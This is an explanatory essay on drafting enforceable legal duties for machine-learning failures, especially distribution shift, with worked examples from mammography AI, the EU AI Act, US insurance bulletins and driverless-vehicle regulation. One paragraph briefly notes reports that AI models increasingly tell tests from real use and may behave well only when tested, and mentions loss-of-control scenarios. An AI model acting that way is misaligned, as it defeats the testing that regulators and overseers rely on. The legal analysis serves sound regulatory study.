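# How legislation can specify distribution shift and other machine-learning failures enforceably

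## What can go wrong with a machine-learning system, and what makes a rule about it enforceable

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. It can cause a system that passed every test to start failing even though its code has not changed. Lawmakers who want to regulate such failures have to turn a statistical idea into a duty that a regulator can apply and a court can uphold, and whose breach a claimant can prove. To do that, they need to understand both the failure and what makes a legal duty enforceable.

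### What a test score measures

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To build a tumour detector, developers collect scans that doctors already know do or do not show a tumour. A training program runs each scan through the model, compares the output with the known answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model responds to whatever patterns went along with tumours in that collection. Some of those patterns come from the tumours and others from the scanner, the hospital or the year, and training does not reliably separate the two.

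Developers then test the model on examples they held back, usually a random portion of the same collection. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, a condition that *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) puts at the start of its argument. The paper describes an early handwriting-recognition contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, in which Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with less than 1% error on held-back Census writing did substantially worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later fixed the benchmark by redividing the samples so that both groups appeared in training and test, but developers can't do the same with a hospital's future patients.

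The passage of time can have the same effect as a change of writers. Thomas and his co-authors tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated material and grouped the scores by year. As the material became more recent, scores fell on a task about scientific citations and rose on questions about news articles. A single published accuracy figure for either version therefore depends on which years its testers included.

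### One model, two scanners

Statisticians describe the situation with two quantities. Write X for the inputs (the scans) and Y for the correct answers (tumour or no tumour). The probability of meeting a given scan together with a given answer is

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

where P(X) describes which inputs turn up and P(Y | X) how likely each answer is for a given input. If P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, the inputs have changed while the right answer for any particular input has stayed put. The technical name is covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

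Now take a scan reader that detects 95% of tumours on scanner A and 75% on scanner B. At the hospital where its developer tested it, 90% of the patients with tumours go through scanner A and 10% through scanner B. The overall detection rate is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%.

A second hospital buys the same system but owns mostly B machines, so that its mix is 30/70:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%.

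The model and its detection rate on each scanner have not changed, but it now misses 190 of every 1,000 patients with tumours, up from 70. The 93% overall rate depended on the first hospital's mix of scanners as well as on the model. Even at that hospital, patients on scanner B already had only a 75% chance of detection.

A law that required 90% detection overall would make this product lawful in one building and unlawful in the next, and the developer could fairly reply that it had sold the same product to both. A law that required detection to be measured separately for each scanner would expose the weakness in either building, provided somebody had recorded which machine took which image. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide shifts into an observable and an unobservable part and point out that the established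 corrections deal only with the observable part. Their paper is about language models, but a hospital with no record of its scanners would have the same problem.

Real mammography data resemble the example, with more moving parts. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's screening system on mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service. The system recalled 10.9% of women for further examination when the images came from a newer Hologic machine, against 6.3% on an older machine from the same manufacturer. (A recall rate counts alarms, not tumours found, so these figures are no direct match for the 95% and 75% above.)

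The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with an alarm threshold set on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human reader. Its AUC, which measures how well a system ranks cancers above healthy cases across all possible thresholds, stayed at 0.98, so an inspector who checked only AUC would have seen nothing wrong. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to a combination of new machines, human readers who had begun recalling fewer women, and a different mix of cases.

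A software upgrade can make the same scanner behave like a different one. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023), recall rates rose about threefold after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. A rule might have to cover many versions. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 British machines and found seven models running up to seven software versions each, for a total of 36 combinations, not counting image-processing settings.

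Changes in population do similar damage. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a pancreatic-cancer detector whose sensitivity for tumours under 2 cm was 92.1% in Taiwan and 63.1% in an American cohort. Sensitivity held up better in the radiology studies that *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews, mostly staying above 85% on outside data, but specificity, the share of healthy cases a system correctly clears, fell by as much as 24%.

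### When the right answers move

Sometimes P(Y | X) is what changes: the same input now calls for a different answer. This is concept drift, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls it perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since the link between input and answer is exactly what the model set out to estimate. (Label shift is a further possibility, in which the answers become more or less common, as when cancer rates rise, while each kind of case looks as it did.)

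These categories are harder to separate in practice. The Epic Sepsis Model warns American clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts.

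That may have been concept drift, if signs that once pointed to bacterial sepsis now pointed to a virus. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the alerts may have been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and the alert counts alone cannot show whether concept drift occurred. A legal duty that depended on which kind of shift had occurred would have been unenforceable here for lack of evidence.

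The model can also cause the change. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases.

In one case, doctors withhold an artificial-lung treatment from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts 9% for a transplant patient, the doctors withhold the treatment, and the patient dies. After several years of such deaths, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts 0% for the next patient of that type. In the other case, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse. Doctors step in and it does not collapse, so the records now contain what looks like a false alarm.

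Accuracy after deployment is therefore an unreliable basis for a legal rule. A rule that penalised falling accuracy would penalise the blood-pressure model, whose warnings worked, and allow the one that helped to kill people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that still perform well after deployment but whose use does harm. Excusing providers for shifts with outside causes would not help much either, because shift in practice is rarely caused entirely by outside factors or entirely by the model, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) observe in *Partially Performative Prediction*.

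Other failures need different rules. Deliberate manipulation means altering an input to make the model err, or tampering with the data it learns from. False output is the fabricated information, flawed code or misleading medical advice that general-purpose systems such as chatbots can produce. For a drafter, deception means that a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the same report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

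### The parts of an enforceable duty

Environmental regulators had to think about enforceability well before AI came along. A January 1995 memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency said that factories could avoid the rules for major polluters by accepting a cap on their emissions, but only if the cap was enforceable "as a legal and practical matter". It has to be both, because a legally valid duty is useless if nobody can find out whether anyone has broken it.

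For a machine-learning system, a duty that meets that standard has to settle seven things, whether in one clause or several:

1. Who owes it: the developer, the hospital that uses the system, or both.
2. What that party must do or achieve, such as carrying out a test or reaching a detection rate.
3. Under which conditions: which scanners, which patients, over what period.
4. How anyone measures compliance: the metric, the data and the number of cases.
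5. What counts as breach, including whether one bad month is enough.
6. Who has to prove it, and who holds the records.
7. What follows: a fine, a ban on use, an order to repair, compensation.

Whether to require actions or results has already been disputed in American environmental law. San Francisco's Clean Water Act permit made the city responsible for the quality of the water into which it discharged. In March 2025 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that such terms exceeded the EPA's authority (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). End-result terms "do not spell out what a permittee must do or refrain from doing", according to a passage quoted in Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*. Permits can still limit what the city itself discharges.

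The ruling interprets one statute and does not bind a legislature that writes a new one, but its distinction carries over rather well to machine learning. The 81% at the second hospital is like the condition of the bay, since both depend partly on other people. The 75% on scanner B is closer to the discharge from the developer's own pipe.

The practical half of the EPA's phrase is hard to satisfy because a system's performance is hard to measure and prove. Kelly and colleagues needed up to 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that Google's system had missed, because some tumours surface only at the next screening. They estimate that measuring performance in a subgroup to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their London deployment had recorded 73 such cancers after about two months at 12 sites. Quarterly detection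 rates for each scanner at each hospital would therefore be mostly noise, and a statute that required them would look stricter than it was.

### Testing "systems shall be robust"

If a law said only "Systems shall be robust," nobody would have a duty to comply, since a system cannot pay a fine or appear in court. Article 15(1) of the European Union's AI Act also places its requirement on the system, saying that high-risk systems must be designed to achieve an appropriate level of robustness. But Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for compliance, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains.

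The sentence does require a result of a sort, but robustness is the ability to keep a stated level of performance under stated changes in inputs or conditions, and the sentence specifies neither. Researchers often measure robustness as accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on altered data, where a smaller gap means a more robust model. For the scan reader, the gap is 20 points between scanners or 12 between hospitals, and the sentence doesn't specify which one counts. By this measure, a system that found 75% of tumours on both scanners would be perfectly robust because it would have no gap, even though it would serve patients on scanner A far worse than the current scan reader does and patients on scanner B no better.

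Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act also lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, and that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another. The London deployment similarly looked fine when measured by AUC but poor when measured by recall rate.

The Act's standard for breach is "appropriate level" in one paragraph and "as resilient as possible" in another. Nolte and colleagues sensibly read the second as an explanation of the first, but this gives no threshold that a provider could be shown to have missed. Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither word. The bare sentence does not specify how to prove a breach or what the consequences would be.

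Broad wording still has advantages. The same article of the AI Act has to cover medical devices, credit scoring and university admissions, and no single number would suit them all. A general duty can also cover failures that nobody foresaw. The missing parts may be in other articles, technical standards or official guidance, but they must exist somewhere with legal force by the time a case arises.

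For the scan reader, at least, one could write them down directly. An illustrative clause, with placeholder numbers:

> Before a hospital uses a tumour-detection system, the provider shall show the regulator that the system detected at least 90% of no fewer than 200 confirmed cancers on each scanner model the hospital will use with it. The regulator shall prohibit use of the system with any scanner model for which the provider has not shown this.

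Scanner A passes and scanner B fails in both hospitals, regardless of each hospital's mix of scanners. A software upgrade to scanner A the following spring would still go undetected.

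## Writing a legal definition of distribution shift

The illustrative clause for the scan reader required a test before first use, so it did not cover the software upgrade on scanner A the following spring. To cover the upgrade, a drafter has to describe it in terms general enough to include changes nobody has thought of yet, and attach a duty to that description. American insurance regulators have written a definition that is close to what is needed. Colorado's insurance regulator uses the same term in a binding rule but does not define it, and the EU's AI Act uses different words.

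Three questions help compare legal definitions of distribution shift. First, does the definition specify a baseline? Whether a shift has occurred can depend on the starting point. Second, does it cover harmless shifts? This year's patients never exactly match last year's, and most of the differences do no harm. Third, could an inspector apply it in a few weeks using ordinary records?

### "Model drift" in the insurance bulletin

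NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, which each state's regulator can issue in its own name (NAIC, 2023). It defines "model drift" as "the decay of a model's performance over time" caused by underlying changes between training and deployment, such as changes in the "definitions, distributions, and/or statistical properties" of the data. According to the law firm Day Pitney, NAIC added this definition and others when it revised its July 2023 draft, and also removed a formal definition of "bias".

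If customers of a car insurer start working from home and drive half as far, the distribution has changed for the model that sets their prices. If the claims department starts recording windscreen repairs as claims, the definition has changed, because "claim" now covers more than it did in the old records. Statisticians don't usually list changed definitions as a separate kind of shift, but they are common in business records and NAIC did well to include them. The words "such as" leave the list open, so it can also cover concept drift.

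The definition requires both a cause and an effect, so it excludes harmless shifts. If the customers change but the predictions stay as good as before, there is no drift under this definition.

The definition sets the training data as the baseline for the data, but it sets no baseline for performance. Decay could be measured from the score on held-back examples, the first month of use or the best quarter on record. This matters for the second hospital, where the scan reader found 81% of tumours from the first day. Any statistician would call that distribution shift, but performance did not decay "over time". The same problem would arise for an insurer that bought a model trained on data about another state's drivers.

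Clause 3.4 of the bulletin comes closer to a usable test, though it doesn't mention drift. It suggests comparing a model's performance on unseen data from the time of development with its performance after implementation. That comparison has a baseline, would expose the second hospital's problem at once and produces two numbers an inspector can ask to see. But NAIC offers it only as one form of validation, alongside expert review and "other methods". In a discussion reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, a speaker named Stevens said "there are lots of methods for testing model drift" and added that companies should detail theirs. Two insurers with the same model could choose different methods and reach different answers.

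Clause 3.3(c), on monitoring, lists model drift among the assessments that an insurer's written AI programme should address "where appropriate". Almost all of the bulletin is phrased as what regulators "expect" or insurers "should" do, and its closing paragraphs let an insurer show compliance with the law by other means. As the legal news service JD Supra points out, the bulletin is not a model law or regulation. Regulators therefore cannot fine an insurer for breaching the bulletin alone, but they can fine it under the statutes the bulletin relies on, such as those on unfair trade practices. NAIC reads these as forbidding inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory decisions, whatever tools the insurer used. Drift is at most evidence that a decision broke one of those laws.

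Wisconsin, for example, adopted the bulletin as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025). It filled NAIC's blanks with its own statutes, copied the drift definition word for word and said the purpose was to "remind" companies of existing law. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC's list (2026). Virginia issued it as an administrative letter and Washington as a "technical assistance advisory", titles that suggest advice more than command. NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately, as states with their own rules or guidance. Connecticut adopted the bulletin in February 2024 and has since proposed further requirements. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that insurers would also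 need ways to halt unauthorised AI actions.

NAIC has kept the definition unchanged in a draft questionnaire for insurance examinations, included in the August 2026 papers of its *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). One item asks about limits on inputs "outside the domain of the training data", which describes out-of-distribution inputs without using the term. Another lists "model drift" and "performance degradation" as separate things to test, although NAIC's own definition makes drift a kind of performance degradation. NAIC therefore seems to treat drift sometimes as the cause of degradation and sometimes as the degradation itself.

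The American Council of Life Insurers, an industry group, wrote to the working group in July, objecting that several other definitions were ambiguous or too broad. It did not object to this one, perhaps because little depends on it yet.

### Colorado's duty without a definition

Colorado uses the term "model drift" in a binding rule. Section 5.A.12 of the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to life, private car and health insurers whose models use outside consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits. They must document how they monitor the models' performance, "including accounting for model drift". Each year, an officer must sign a statement of compliance, or the insurer must file a plan to correct what is wrong. Penalties range from fines to loss of the insurer's licence, and the insurer remains responsible for models it buys from vendors.

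The regulation's definitions section covers fifteen terms, but not model drift. This is a problem because the regulation is about unfair racial discrimination, and "performance" could mean either how well a model predicts claims or how evenly its errors fall across racial groups. A model's overall accuracy can stay the same for years while its errors shift from one group to another. An insurer that tracked only accuracy could therefore truthfully sign the statement for Section 5.A.12 without having checked for such a shift. The preceding clause requires a description of tests for discrimination, which reduces this risk but doesn't define drift.

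An inspector can easily establish that the document is missing, but it is a matter of opinion whether three lines about a quarterly chart amount to "accounting for" drift. The regulation also requires insurers to keep a version-controlled inventory of their models and explain any material change to the inventory. Those records can at least show which version was running when performance fell.

Colorado's duty would be stronger if it included the NAIC's definition. A court might well apply that definition anyway, though the regulation does not refer to it.

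### "Errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act neither defines distribution shift nor uses the term. Article 15(1), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". Article 15(4) requires them to be as resilient as possible against "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its "environment".

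Nolte and colleagues match Article 15(4), which covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies", to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which concerns shifted or noisy data. One of their examples of a shift is an upgrade to a new X-ray machine. Their reading suits the article's purpose, and the word "environment" supports it. But in ordinary speech a new mammography machine is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency, since it works perfectly and probably takes better pictures than the old one. A provider facing a fine could therefore argue that nothing in the hospital was wrong or faulty. The regulator would have to answer that the mismatch between the machine and the training data is itself the "inconsistency". A few more words in the article, such as "including differences between training data and data in use", would have settled the point.

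The feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, is the only cause of shift that the Act describes. The duty to address loops applies to systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market, which Nolte and colleagues take to mean online learning, where a model updates itself continuously as data arrive. The intensive-care model does not fit this reading well, because its developers retrained it in one batch, after years of deaths that its own predictions had helped bring about. A model that nobody retrains can also change its surroundings. For such cases Nolte and colleagues rely on Article 15(1) instead, because a loop can reduce accuracy whether or not the system is still learning.

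They also find four general problems in Article 15, and a definition of shift would run into each of them.

The EU AI Act does not define robustness, a term new to EU legislation. Recitals 27 and 75 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) refer instead to "technical robustness", and Recital 27 includes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use, which Article 15 treats as cybersecurity. Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity by intention, with 15(4) covering accidents and 15(5) covering attacks. The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does not make this distinction, and its "cyber threats" include harmful events that nobody intended. A certificate under that Act still counts towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them, so one certificate may have to fit two meanings of "cybersecurity".

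Classifying failures by intention is also hard in practice. Suppose the scan reader starts missing tumours because the contrast of one hospital's images has changed slightly. A software upgrade or an intruder could have caused the change, and the altered images could be identical in both cases. Nolte and colleagues read the duty on accidents as stricter than the duty on attacks, because providers have more control over accidents. If they are right, a provider with an unexplained drop in performance would have an incentive to blame an attacker. A definition that referred only to the data would let an inspector establish the shift first and investigate the cause afterwards.

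The difference between a system and a model also complicates a definition. The AI Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models, which are one component among sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that prepares the inputs. Nolte and colleagues argue for assessing each component and then combining the results. Assessing the system instead of the model can reverse a finding about shift. If the scan reader had a filter that sent images from unfamiliar scanners to a human reader, its model would still perform poorly on scanner B, but the system would handle the shift. NAIC's definition refers to the model's performance and does not clearly account for the filter.

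American insurers have faced the same confusion. Life insurers complained in their letter that NAIC's earlier draft used "AI System Model" without defining it, which left companies unsure whether to report on models, systems or both. The August draft defines "AI Model" separately and tells companies to discuss doubtful cases with the regulator.

The next difficulty is that the Act requires accuracy without explaining its role in measuring robustness, and the word has two meanings: the share of all outputs that are correct, or good performance by whatever metric suits the task. Using the first meaning can hide a serious shift. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the system's detection rate falls from 95% to 75%. It then misses 2 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 0.4. If false alarms stay the same, the share of correct outputs falls by only 0.16 percentage points, which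 few people would call a failure. An annex to the Act requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as overall, and a drafter could extend this to groups of machines.

The Act also leaves "lifecycle" and "consistently" undefined. Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", and Nolte and colleagues cannot tell whether that is a synonym for "lifecycle" or means only the years in operation. For "consistently", they turn to the usual statistical measure, the variance of a metric over time, and note that some variation is unavoidable and how much is tolerable depends on context.

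Another drawback of variance as a legal test is that it doesn't distinguish decline from improvement. If the scan reader's detection rates over four quarters are 93%, 93%, 81% and 81%, the mean is 87% and each quarter is six points away from it, so the variance is 36. If the system improves instead and the rates come in the opposite order, the variance is still 36. A drafter who wants to prohibit decline therefore has to refer to decline explicitly and specify the baseline it is measured from.

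| Text | Baseline | Harmless shifts | Can an inspector apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model bulletin, "model drift" | Training data, but no starting level of performance | Excluded, because performance must decay | In part: the definition fixes no method or threshold |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1, Section 5.A.12 | None | Unclear, because the term is undefined | Yes for a missing document, hardly for poor monitoring |
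| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | None | Probably excluded if no error, fault or inconsistency results | Not without a standard or official guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(1), "perform consistently" | Implicitly, the system's own earlier performance | Excluded if performance holds steady | Only once someone fixes a metric and a permitted variation |

### Defining the cause, the drop or the harm

A legislature that started afresh could define shift by its statistical cause, by the drop in performance or by the harm to people.

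The first would cover any difference between two distributions, or, in the notation used for the two scanners,

P_test(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y).

I have put test data on the left where most texts, NAIC's included, put training data.

The test data are a better baseline for a law than the training data, because the published score measures performance only on the test data. If a model were trained on data from scanners A and B but tested only on data from scanner A, scanner B's data would not be new to it, but the score still wouldn't show how well it performs on them.

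The great advantage of defining shift by its cause is speed. An inspector can compare images from before and after an upgrade within days, without waiting to learn which patients had cancer. The drawback is that some difference always exists, so every system would always count as shifted.

Limiting the definition to "statistically significant" differences makes things worse, because significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. Suppose half the women in the test data were over 60. With 100,000 test cases and 100,000 new ones, a rise to 50.5% is significant at the usual 5% level, but with 1,000 of each, a rise to 54% is not. A large screening programme would therefore have to report a trivial change, while a small hospital could ignore one eight times as big.

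Defining the failure as a drop in performance excludes the trivial cases. However, measuring the drop again requires correct answers, which took up to 39 months to collect for Google's screening system. The definition would also count the blood-pressure model as failing because doctors acted on its warnings. It lacks a starting level too, but that is easier to supply. Article 15(3) of the AI Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and a law could define failure as performance below the declared level. The second hospital could then show a failure from the first day, because the system scored 81% there against a declared 93%. Providers would respond by declaring lower figures, but buyers would at least see them.

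Harm is the most familiar of the three to lawyers. NAIC's bulletin, for example, defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that hurts a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. This definition needs no statistics and works for any technology. But it adds nothing to existing law, since the outcome counts only if it was already illegal, and it leaves the injured person to discover the problem. A driver whose premium is too high because a model has drifted has no obvious way to find out.

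Proving the cause of an individual injury is harder still. Suppose an upgrade lowers the scan reader's detection rate from 95% to 92%, so that it misses 8 tumours in every 100 instead of 5. If the upgraded reader finds no tumour that the old one would have missed, the upgrade caused 3 of the 8 misses. For any one of those eight patients, the chance that the upgrade caused the miss is 37.5%. In an ordinary American civil case, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so on these figures alone all eight would lose, although the upgrade injured three of them.

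A statute does not have to choose one definition for every purpose. It can use a change in the data to trigger a new test, a drop in performance to justify a ban, and harm to decide who receives compensation. For the first of these, an illustrative definition with placeholder numbers might read:

> "Change in inputs" means that a hospital uses the system with a scanner model or software version that is absent from the approved test record, or that the system's recall rate over any 1,000 consecutive examinations differs from the rate in that record by more than three percentage points.

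The upgrade to scanner A now counts as a shift on the day of installation. A harmless upgrade counts too, which is acceptable if the only consequence is a retest. The recall rate is meant to cover causes that nobody listed, such as the changed mix of cases in London. The definition requires at least 1,000 examinations because, with a normal recall rate of 8% and only 200 examinations, chance alone would produce a three-point difference more than one time in ten. Neither half of the definition would catch a change that made the system miss more cancers while recalling the same number of women.

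## Stating the conditions the system was built for

The definition of "change in inputs" works only if there is an approved test record. Without one, the hospital could show that somebody had upgraded scanner A, but not whether the upgraded machine was new to the system or exactly what the developer had tested. An inspector needs a written baseline to prove a shift, and laws obtain it from providers in three forms.

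The shortest description of these conditions is a statement of intended purpose, such as "detects tumours in screening mammograms". Every product has one, but it is too coarse to distinguish scanner A from scanner B, since both produce screening mammograms. A description of the training data is more specific, giving the number of images and the hospitals, machines and years they came from. A statistician can compare new images with it, but it doesn't state which conditions the model can handle. An operational design domain addresses this directly by setting out in writing the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The most detailed rules about such domains concern driverless vehicles.

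### Roads, weather and light

A domain for a self-driving car might be motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, at up to 90 km/h, with no snow and no more than light rain. The standard definition comes from SAE International, an engineering society. DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, quotes the definition, which covers "environmental, geographic and time specifications" as well as road and traffic features. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, adds a hierarchy of headings under which manufacturers can set out the conditions.

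California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a manufacturer applying for a permit to identify its operational design domain and certify that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves in areas outside it. The manufacturer must also disclose the conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, or explain how they disengage safely. The regulation's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones. The person who completes the documents must sign them under penalty of perjury.

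The manufacturer must then describe how the vehicle reacts when it leaves the domain or meets one of the disclosed conditions. The vehicle might hand control to a driver, move out of the traffic lanes or come to a "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

Before applying, a car manufacturer must test for at least 50,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". The rule does not divide those miles among conditions. If 2% of the 50,000 miles were on wet roads, that would be 1,000 wet miles. Even with no collisions in those miles, the true rate could be as high as 3 collisions per 1,000 wet miles at the usual 95% confidence limit. Wet roads here correspond to scanner B in the two-scanner example. For heavy lorries, the regulation also requires testing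 to cover all the conditions in which the system will operate, but it sets no minimum for each condition.

Changes to the domain are better controlled. A manufacturer needs approval before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, changes the hours of operation or removes a disclosed restriction. Cars that have stayed out of snow cannot start driving in it after a software update until the DMV approves, and the application requires another 25,000 miles of testing. But these triggers are all actions by the manufacturer, so none of them would require a new application if electric scooters became common in a city.

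Because the domain is written down, the DMV can also impose a restriction narrower than a ban. It can remove an area, a type of road or a kind of weather from the permit and restore it once the manufacturer shows that it has dealt with the problem.

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles rely more on the vehicle's own abilities. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer chooses the domain, but the vehicle must be able to recognise rain and snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, its geographical area. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary it must bring itself to a safe stop and warn any operator. It needs to anticipate the boundary because braking under the regulation should normally not exceed 4 m/s². At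 that rate a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, so if it noticed the boundary only on crossing it, it would stop outside the domain.

European manufacturers also have to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that was worse than human drivers at junctions would therefore fail, even if it was safer overall. The approval authority's tests must include critical scenarios, such as reaching the domain's boundary, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives voluntary guidance on the tests. Each vehicle also has to log the time, position and software version for every emergency stop of this kind, and the reason where appropriate. An investigator can compare that log with weather records.

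UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, leaves less for the manufacturer to decide. It allows the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments agreed in 2022 raised its speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. A driver remains in the seat to take over.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | California permit |
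|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the domain | Regulators fix road type and top speed; the manufacturer declares the rest | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, but the DMV can shrink it |
| Road type | No pedestrians or cyclists; barrier between directions | Vehicle must recognise road category and lane markings | Manufacturer declares it; a new type needs approval |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Safe and lawful speed; 30 km/h cap for automated parking | A rise of more than 15 mph needs approval |
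| Rain and snow | Manufacturer declares limits | Vehicle must recognise both | Manufacturer discloses what the vehicle cannot handle reliably |
| Light | Manufacturer declares limits | Vehicle must recognise light intensity and time of day | A change in operating hours needs approval |
| At the boundary | Driver takes over, or the vehicle stops | Vehicle stops and warns any operator | Manufacturer describes the reaction in advance |

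In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They are not all in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A parallel text exists for countries such as the United States that belong to a different vehicle agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each is expected to start incorporating the text into its own rules or give notice of why it cannot.

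Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety argument and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the wording of the domain more important, because a manufacturer arguing that its vehicle is safe has to start by stating where and when, whereas a fixed test has the same conditions for everyone.

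### Two domains in one aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal offers technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and was open for public comment for three months, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA calls for evidence that a system performs its function "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", including robustness tests and performance monitoring. This evidence does not show how the system would perform on inputs from outside that domain.

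Unlike the road rules, EASA's aviation framework separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. For a camera system that recognises runways, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in good visibility, which a pilot can check. The neural network receives only pixels, so its design domain has to cover the angle of the sun, the distance to the runway and the contrast of the markings. A low sun on a wet runway could be within the system's operational domain but outside the network's design domain. The flight would be within its permitted conditions, but the rest of the system or the pilot would have to handle an input the network was never designed for.

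Translating one domain into the other is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving "only limited guidance" on how to do it. A legal duty would need to describe both domains, because an inspector can check the weather at an airport, but a claim about distribution shift is about the pixels the system receives.

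### The AI Act's general version

The AI Act combines parts of all three baselines rather than listing conditions such as rain, fog and lane markings. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. Article 10(4) requires data sets to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data or give relevant information about the training and test data.

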